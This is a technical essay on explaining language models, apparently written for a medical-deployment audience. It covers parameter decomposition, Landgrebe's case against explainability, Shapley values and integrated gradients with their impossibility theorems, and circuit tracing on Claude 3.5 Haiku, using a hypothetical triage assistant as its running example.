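In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". If an explanation only has to identify pieces of the network that produce "her" by themselves, six are enough, and they raise the probability to 0.895. They also form a plausible explanation, since some carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next position, and the others respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. But when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to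 leave on, the probability of "her" drops below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the word by themselves, but they don't prevent the rest of the network from changing the prediction.

A search that includes the adversary keeps 150 pieces for the same word, and the probability then falls only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest pathways through the 150 and did not try to understand the rest. A reader who saw only the six-piece version would have no reason to suspect that it left anything out.

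VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts than transcoders, which are substitute components that imitate a layer using features that are easier to label. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations, and VPD's advantage disappeared when the training was matched. The best transcoders then did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained in, but their errors grew between 3 and 20 times when the conditions changed, for example when each one received activations that earlier substitutes had already distorted. VPD's errors stayed roughly constant. A transcoder can apparently learn to compensate for its neighbours' mistakes, which improves accuracy but is not something the original network does.

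As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues hand-edited a piece of the model that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its u direction to favour the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the parameters. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit close to the emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model happened to have a few dedicated pieces.

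There are two further reasons for caution about VPD. First, training it again from a different random start gives noticeably different pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues are not sure that a single correct set exists. Second, the network that estimates which pieces matter has about 540 million parameters, by the dimensions they report, which makes it eight times as large as the model it helps to explain, and it is just as opaque.

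Bushnaq and colleagues write that "the explanations of the model's behavior we provide here are incomplete". Their diagrams show how strongly one part of the model affects another on a given text, but not the rule that produces the effect, so nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram without also running the model.

### Landgrebe's argument, four years later

Landgrebe argued in 2022 that people can interpret neural networks but never explain them. An explanation in his sense must be exact or nearly so, and his standard is Maxwell's equations, which describe electromagnetic fields with a handful of variables. He compares an interpretation to a sermon on a biblical text and judges its quality by whether people with similar backgrounds take the same meaning from it.

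His main argument has three premises: people can follow only a few variables, networks have millions or billions of interacting terms, and anything short enough to understand is only an interpretation. He says such an interpretation may help people see a model's limits, but they cannot rely on it from one input to the next.

He adds that networks imitate systems such as human language and the weather, for which science has no causal models, and that an approximation is no easier to understand than the system it approximates. This is the weaker argument, because an engineer can rerun a network with one part removed as often as necessary, which nobody can do with yesterday's weather.

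The parameter results weaken the third premise. Shi and colleagues distinguish several strengths of claim about a feature. A modest claim is that someone can read the feature from the activations. A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes the behaviour in the expected way, and the strongest is that an account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. The emoticon edit supports the middle claim, because Bushnaq and colleagues predicted what changing one piece would do, made the change and got the predicted result. This shows what a part of the network causes, regardless of what meaning anyone experiences when reading about it.

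One of Landgrebe's own examples supports the same conclusion. Researchers used maps of the important parts of an image and found that a classifier was recognising horses by a note printed on the pictures. When they put the note on pictures of cars, the classifier called the cars horses. Landgrebe classes this as interpretation, but the researchers had identified a cause, and their experiment supported it.

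The second premise is also somewhat weaker than it appears. A network does have as many terms as he says, but counting the terms in the equation overstates how many things a person would have to follow. For a token in the small model, a person would have to follow 205 pieces rather than 28 million separate parameters.

The premise about human limits still holds, and the princess sentence is good evidence for it. A person can keep six pieces in mind, but the six-piece account is wrong about what the network needs. The 150-piece account is closer to the truth, and the researchers who found it did not try to understand all of it. If a small model needs 150 pieces to produce one pronoun, Landgrebe's demand for a nearly exact explanation with a handful of variables seems impossible to meet even there.

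His conclusion holds in practice for models of current size. Solar Open 2 has about 3,700 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 24,000 times as many. Nobody knows whether the number of pieces per token would stay in the hundreds or grow with the model, so "never" is still too strong. But a hospital that has to decide this year whether to use an assistant built on a large model cannot expect to have a decomposition of that model.

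### Certifying instead of explaining

Landgrebe proposes instead that AI systems be certified the way regulators certify aircraft. He says engineers cannot model exactly how lift works, but they can specify the conditions under which an aircraft may fly and test it against them. He would build an AI system as a chain of components, most of which could be neural networks. The last component has to be deterministic and follow explicit rules, so that testers can check its results against a specification.

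His example is a chatbot for an electricity company. The early components translate a customer's sentence into logical formulas. A theorem prover, a program that draws strict logical inferences, then checks whether these formulas amount to a known request, such as cancelling a contract. A set of rules carries out the request, or passes the sentence to an employee if no formula fits.

A triage assistant of this type would use a network to extract the symptoms from a message and a fixed rule to choose the answer. The rule might be that any adult with chest pain gets "emergency". A doctor could read the rule, object to it and explain it to a patient. If the man with the heart attack still got "home", someone could tell from the log whether the rule was bad or the network had missed his chest pain. The original assistant does not separate extracting symptoms from choosing the answer.

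The rule always gives the same answer for the same list of symptoms, but a network that samples its output can extract different lists from the same message. Landgrebe therefore claims too much when he says that the result will be deterministic even if earlier components are stochastic. He concedes that the guarantee holds only if the translation into formulas is correct, and the translation is the hard part. If a patient reports chest pain by writing that "an elephant is sitting on me" and the network misses it, even a certified rule will send him home.

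The design is also less flexible, as Landgrebe acknowledges. Patients describe situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Passing every unclear message to a nurse would be safe, but it may leave the assistant with little to do. However, the network's smaller task is easier to test than whole paragraphs of advice, because the hospital can take messages from patients whose symptoms it knows and count how often the network misses chest pain. The count would not explain any particular miss.

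## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

An engineer can look for the cause of a particular error without examining the network's internals. If a patient's message mentions chest pain, age and a session at the gym, the engineer can change parts of the message to see which one made the assistant more likely to recommend staying at home. Attribution methods quantify this by dividing a model's output among the parts of its input, such as words, sentences or listed symptoms, and scoring each part's contribution.

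### Shapley values

Suppose two invented risk models estimate the probability of a heart attack from two symptoms.

| Symptoms present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5% | 5% |
| chest pain only | 20% | 35% |
| breathlessness only | 15% | 30% |
| both | 60% | 60% |

One simple way to score a symptom is to remove it and measure how far the predicted risk falls. Model A gives a patient with chest pain and breathlessness a risk of 60%. Removing chest pain alone lowers the risk by 45 percentage points, and removing breathlessness alone lowers it by 40. These add up to 85, although the two symptoms together raised the risk by only 55. The total is too high because the symptoms reinforce each other in model A, and removing them one at a time counts that effect twice.

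The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids the double counting by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging each part's contribution:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S runs over every set of parts that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

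With two symptoms there are two orderings. Chest pain adds 15 points if it comes first (5 to 20) and 45 if it comes second (15 to 60), so its Shapley value is 30. Breathlessness adds 10 or 40, so its value is 25. The two values now add up to 55, the full rise from 5 to 60.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that only one solution within a class of additive scores has a certain set of desirable properties. One of these is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output with all the parts and the output with none.

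Calculating exact Shapley values for n parts of an input requires running the model on all 2ⁿ combinations of those parts. Ten sentences require 1,024 runs and thirty require more than a billion, so most software estimates the values from a sample of the combinations. Whoever calculates the values must also choose how to represent an absent sentence, because deleting it, replacing it with a blank and replacing it with a sentence from another patient can all give different scores.

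### Integrated gradients

Methods based on gradients need less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes very slightly. The gradient at the input itself can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of x.

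Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores are also complete, since they add up to F(x) − F(x′). 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough to approximate them. For a language model, x consists of the numbers that represent each token inside the network, so most points on the line between x′ and x don't correspond to any word.

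The two methods can disagree even on a function that just returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first number the whole score of 1, because it is the smaller one all the way along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

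They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms. But if two methods are each the only one to satisfy some reasonable set of axioms, a hospital can't choose between their scores on the basis of those axioms alone.

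### Choosing a number to explain

Both methods need a numerical output, but the triage assistant gives a word drawn at random. The best number to use is the probability of "home", which is 9% whichever word is drawn. If an engineer instead counted "home" as 1 and anything else as 0, two runs on the identical message would differ 16% of the time (2 × 0.09 × 0.91), and an irrelevant word in the message could look important only because the random number had changed.

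*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how random outputs affect Shapley values. Most combinations of input parts enter the calculation several times, as positive and negative terms that should cancel. If the program draws a new answer each time, the terms don't cancel, and the scores no longer add up to the right total. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the total, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers makes the scores steadier but doesn't make the total exact.

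*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) reports that Shapley values based on GPT-4o's ratings fluctuate noticeably even at temperature 0, and attributes the fluctuations to the hardware.

Adding up contributions to predict a probability can also give a result below 0 or above 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) therefore fits its additive model to ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. For a probability of 9%, this is about −2.3.

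The number of scores grows with the length of the answer. A 200-token message and a 500-token answer have 100,000 pairs of message and answer tokens to score, not counting the effects of the answer's tokens on each other. *ContextCite* (2024) splits the answer into sentences and measures how the probability of each sentence changes when parts of the input are removed. Because a sentence usually depends on only a few parts of the input, the method can estimate the scores from relatively few trials.

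The input can also affect later parts of an answer through earlier parts. If the assistant writes "This sounds like a pulled muscle" and then "Rest at home", the patient's message may influence the second sentence almost entirely through the first. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores how much each generated token was influenced by all the tokens before it, including the model's own, then averages the scores for each pair of sentences.

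A hospital that rents its model may not see any probabilities. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a token with one of similar meaning and sample many answers to both versions. They then check whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ among themselves. This handles the randomness properly, but with five replacements per token and 20 answers to each, a 200-token message needs 20,000 answers. Rauba and colleagues support the method mainly with illustrative examples because they know of no benchmark for the task.

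### The impossibility theorems

In model B, chest pain always adds 30 points and breathlessness always adds 25, so the Shapley values for the patient with both symptoms are 30 and 25, the same as in model A. If a nurse then finds that the patient has no chest pain, model A's estimate drops to 15%, but model B's drops only to 30%. Nobody could have predicted from the Shapley values which drop would occur, because they are the same for both models.

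*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a much more general result about inferring a model's behaviour from such scores. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. The class of possible models also has to be moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, so that a model's behaviour close to one input places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere.

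The task is to decide, from the scores alone, how the model's output would change if part of the input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test with two success rates: how often it detects a change in the output when there is one, and how often it correctly reports that there is none. Tossing a coin, fair or biased, gives two rates that add up to 1. Their theorems show that no rule based only on the scores can guarantee a higher total across the whole class of models.

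Suppose a model's only input is body temperature, the baseline is 37 °C, and a patient's temperature is 39 °C. Completeness requires the input's score to equal F(39) − F(37), where F is the model's risk estimate. Two models with the same estimates at 37 °C and 39 °C therefore get the same score, even if one's estimate rises steeply just above 39 °C and the other's falls.

The same trick works for models with many inputs because integrated gradients is linear. We can add to any such model a function of temperature alone that is zero at 37 and 39 but very steep around 39. Integrated gradients gives this function a score of zero, so the combined model has the same scores as the original, but its output at a temperature slightly above 39 can differ by any amount.

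The result does not apply to direct testing because direct testing uses information missing from the scores. The engineer enters 39.5 °C and reads the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. They show that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods.

For a one-word triage answer, testing one change to the message takes one extra computation of the probabilities. If the hospital can only count answers, it needs about 380 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in "home" answers from 9% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. The result applies only to that change to that message.

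### Ways around the theorems

The theorems concern the worst case, and an engineer who knows that a model is simple can learn more from its scores. In a linear model, dividing an input's score by its distance from the baseline gives how much the output changes per unit change in that input. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied models of tabular data and asked whether an explanation rules out any behaviour that the prediction alone does not. They found that SHAP explanations do this for sufficiently shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth, and that gradients do it when the function is known to be smooth enough.

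This reply doesn't help much with language models. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" ought to change a triage assistant's answer completely, so a good one can't be smooth in the way the positive results require.

Another reply is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary scores can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and that group scores can succeed. A separate score for the combination of symptoms would distinguish the two risk models, because it would be 30 points in model A and zero in model B. But a message of 20 sentences has 190 pairs and over a million possible groups, so someone has to choose which ones to score.

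Researchers can also give up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method designed to be neither complete nor linear, partly because of the theorems. The theorems therefore don't apply to it, but that doesn't guarantee that its scores are correct.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead proposes changing the model. Blanking out words usually gives a network input unlike its training data, so any change in its output may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the missing word. Including texts with blanks in training makes the test fair by making such input familiar. This seems the most promising of the replies for language models, although it doesn't help a hospital that already has a model.

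### How the scores perform on language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares eight attribution methods against random scores, using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and five datasets that include film reviews and open-ended questions. The test blanks out words at random, with chances that depend on their scores, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. If the scores are accurate, these probabilities should move little when high-scoring words tend to be kept and a lot when they tend to be blanked out.

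Huang and Chan first found that an earlier version of the test was biased toward methods with higher average scores, because those methods kept more words. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132, while integrated gradients kept about 18 and got 0.089. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same share of the words.

With this correction, all eight methods beat random scores on average when the important words tended to stay. The results were much weaker when those words tended to be removed. Random scores then averaged 0.779 on one model and 0.499 on the other, while the best method, Huang and Chan's own, reached 0.919 and 0.520. Three of the eight methods did worse than random on the first model, and two did on the second.

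Most methods also beat random scores only when the share of words was set above half. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, their results give little support to an explanation that highlights three words in a patient's message.

Different methods often disagree. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared integrated gradients with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the effects of many small changes to the input. When both methods ranked the same sets of explanations for 10,880 examples of common-sense questions, they put the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. In *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from transcripts, SHAP and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.362. They agreed on whether a word pointed towards or away from dementia for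 only 11 of the 20 words that integrated gradients ranked highest.

Retraining can change the scores as well. *Signal or noise?* examined heart-trace classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. The variation is still a problem for a hospital that wants to learn about heart disease from the maps, or to reuse last year's explanation after updating the model.

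### Debugging and other modest uses

The scores are more useful as a guide to what to test. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used attribution to rank the input tokens in 60 cases where a language model had made an error. With the best method, masking an average of 1.7 top-ranked tokens was enough to stop the wrong token from being the model's first choice, which confirmed that the error depended on those tokens.

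An engineer could use attribution on the triage assistant in the same way. If "gym" gets a high score for "home", the engineer can try deleting the word or replacing it with "office", then test both changes on other patients' messages. If the score is wrong, the engineer has only wasted a few tests. Günther and colleagues likewise regard uninformative explanations as less of a problem in debugging and exploration than in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on them.

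Even a correct score describes the model rather than the illness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to inputs that are statistically unrelated to the thing being predicted. Suppose one sensor records a pulse plus electrical noise and a second records only the same noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading gets a high score even though it carries no information about the patient's heart by itself.

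Whether such scores help doctors make better decisions has to be tested separately. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add that these methods describe how a prediction came about but don't justify it, and that presenting them as more complete than they are leads to unjustified trust. For example, a high score for "gym" may correctly identify what moved the assistant towards "home", but a visit to the gym is a bad reason to keep a man with chest pain away from a hospital.

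## Tracing one output through the network

An attribution score can connect the word "gym" in a patient's message with the answer "home", but it leaves out every step between them. Circuit tracing tries to fill in those steps, one output token at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

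### Building a more readable copy

Language models have two main kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position separately. Since most MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates their outputs using features that are easier to label.

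At each layer ℓ, the transcoder reads the model's activations x and computes a list of feature activations a. From the features of that layer and all earlier ones, it then computes ŷ, its imitation of the MLP's output:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which switches most features off. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the features sparse, meaning only a few are active on any token. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised error was about 11.5%. For Haiku the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%.

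Replacing the small model's MLPs with the transcoder left its most probable next token unchanged in only half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, an engineer who studied only the modified model would often be explaining an answer that the original didn't give.

### Fitting the copy to one prompt

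Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each position attends to the others), and hold them fixed. They also record and fix the divisors the network uses to rescale its activations. They then add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's imitation.

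*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected copy reproduces the original's logits exactly, but only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy works the way the original does.

With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a fixed weight. Suppose the triage assistant has a feature for urgency. A chest-pain feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the urgency feature's input. A gym feature with an activation of 1.5 and a weight of −0.4 subtracts 0.6, and an error term adds 0.3. The total input is 0.9.

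An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph. The program ignores the signs of the contributions and converts each node's inputs to shares, which for the urgency feature are 57% from chest pain, 29% from the gym and 14% from the error. If A is the table of all these shares, then

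B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500.

People do most of the remaining work. They label a feature by reading texts that activate it and checking which tokens it promotes, then group features that play similar roles. They test the explanation by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

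### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also raised "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut, so the two-step route was only part of the cause.

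Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups first, then suppressed each group of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it output words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

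In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source version of the method, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Before the swap, "Austin" had a probability of 44.1%, and "Sacramento" was not among the five most probable tokens. Afterwards, "Sacramento" had a probability of 30.3% and "Austin" 8.7%.

This is good evidence that the models use a representation of the state, but the interventions were large. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well below zero to change an answer. They suspect this is because their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly. Some of the tests are also easy to pass. With attention frozen, suppressing one feature is almost bound to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because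 the prediction and the test use the same fixed weights, so the change in the final answer is much stronger evidence.

### What the scores measure

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error terms, which nobody can interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens, weighting nodes by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term.

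In the triage example, the urgency feature gets 86% of its input from the chest-pain and gym features. Suppose those two depend only on words in the message, and the logit for "emergency" gets 80% of its input from urgency and 20% from another error term. Completeness is then about 0.87, with each node weighted by its influence on the output and the output itself weighted by 1. The replacement score is lower, at 0.80 × 0.86, or about 0.69. Longer chains usually score lower because errors can enter at every link.

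Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a representative graph made with the small model's largest cross-layer transcoder. On the same prompt, transcoders that each imitate a single layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their paths also tend to be longer, averaging 3.7 links on another prompt, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

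Pruning makes a graph easier to read but lowers its completeness, because the pruned nodes count as errors. The next table shows this trade-off for a prompt where the model completes an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 55 nodes in an afternoon, perhaps, but 30% of the weighted input to them is then unexplained.

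The completeness and replacement scores describe the corrected copy, which can score well without behaving like the original, so a completeness of 0.80 does not mean that an explanation has an 80% chance of being right. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe transcoders for GPT-2 that they trained further to match the model's outputs. The KL divergence from the original clearly improved, falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also distinguishes between imitating each MLP and reproducing the whole model. Its transcoders were much worse at the second task than simplified versions of the model's own neurons.

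Researchers use interventions to test the graph against the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects the graphs predicted. The graphs are therefore fairly good at ordering features by importance, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how accurate the predicted effect sizes are.

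In a broader test, they made the same change in the copy and in the original, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph is therefore more reliable for a short step than for a long chain, although engineers draw graphs mainly to trace long chains.

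Better transcoders have reduced the errors only gradually. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the total number of active features but let the transcoder use them in whichever layers they helped most, instead of giving each layer the same number. On the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base, this method left 27.07% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, compared with 27.64% for equal shares and 32.17% for the older JumpReLU method. The middle layers were the hardest to imitate. With equal shares, more than 40% of the variation in layers 15 to 19 was unexplained, and the new method lowered this by less than two percentage points.

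### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, including the Dallas prompt, are successes.

The method sometimes fails because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the model's answer, "B", mainly to features on the letter B in the question. This is correct but useless, because it doesn't show how the model picked 1945. That choice depended on which words the attention heads attended to, which the graph doesn't explain. Similarly, if a triage assistant's instructions list "emergency", "clinic" and "home", a graph of the answer "home" might trace it to that word in the instructions and leave out the patient's symptoms.

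Error terms can also hide the cause of an output. When Haiku refused an obfuscated harmful request, the graph included features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the words of the request were errors, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues think this is unsurprising because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text. This is a serious weakness for a hospital, since strangely worded messages are among those most likely to need an explanation.

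A third problem is that the graphs show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature that stayed off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but by default the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Similarly, the main cause of a wrong "home" might be a chest-pain feature that failed to activate. An engineer who suspected this could compare the message with a similar one that gets "emergency".

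Even a successful graph must be greatly simplified before people can follow it. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, while a published diagram may have a dozen boxes. The diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the remaining boxes explain.

The labels simplify too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would have to combine several narrower features, with a different set active on each prompt. In their study of addition, they at first mistook a feature that detects a 6 plus a 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could check every two-digit sum, whereas a patient's possible messages are too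 many to check.

The transcoder may also organise the computation differently from the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a reason to decompose the network's parameters instead, because a transcoder's functions have a different form from the network's own. Addition may be an example. The joint report cites evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs show lookup tables for pairs of digits. The graphs can still be useful. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, whereas the same pattern, adding 6 to 6, would have given 92.

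### One token of one run

An attribution graph can only explain a single number. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the standard choice, the logit of one possible next token. For the man who stayed at home, the graph would explain why "home" had a logit of 0, but not why the sampler drew it.

The graph also depends on which number is traced. A feature that raises all three logits equally would appear in the graph as a cause of "home" without making "home" any more likely. Hanna and colleagues' software can instead trace the difference between two logits, and "home" minus "emergency" seems a better target for the triage assistant. By default, the software covers the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if those account for 95% of the probability. If "home" had a probability of 1%, the default graph would leave it out, even though the hospital is most worried about that token.

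A 500-token answer would need 500 graphs, one for each token, and each graph would take the preceding text as given. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful GPU. At that speed, 500 graphs would take one H100 about a week, and people would then have to read them.

Tracing one well-chosen token can sometimes explain more of the output than that token alone. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features there and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but the same change at other tokens had no effect.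 Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. A triage assistant that wrote whole paragraphs might similarly settle its advice before writing the word "home", and an engineer would have to look for the point where it did.

### Adding attention to the graph

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to explain which positions attention heads attend to. A head scores each earlier position by multiplying a query from the current position by a key from the earlier one. Both can be written approximately as sums of features, so multiplying them out splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. The extended graph also shows how much each head contributed to each arrow.

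This recovered part of the missing explanation for the multiple-choice question. Features for a correct answer were active on the text of option B, and the relevant heads tended to attend to such features, especially when the context required a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs coming from other tokens.

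The researchers also asked Haiku yes-or-no questions about whether a banana is yellow or red. Some attention heads responded when the colour matched the fruit, and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without first calculating the total. A model may therefore check an answer differently from how it would produce one, which matters if a hospital plans to have the assistant check its own advice.

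To keep the number of paths through attention manageable in this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which find features in the activations at each layer but don't imitate the MLPs. The steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the explanation may apply only to inputs very close to the original. The method also explains the score for each position, but it doesn't directly explain the competition between positions that determines where the head attends.

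OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, also replaces the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes the replacement, a large set of simple attention heads of which only a few are active on each token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers online graphs made this way for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that led each head to attend where it did.

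Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports further training that made GPT-2 use far fewer attention links. Accounting for 90% of an arrow in the graph then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. In a graph of how the model produced the opposite of "large", five heads were enough instead of more than forty. These graphs explain the retrained model, so they would help a hospital only if it used that model with patients.

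### Longer outputs and many prompts

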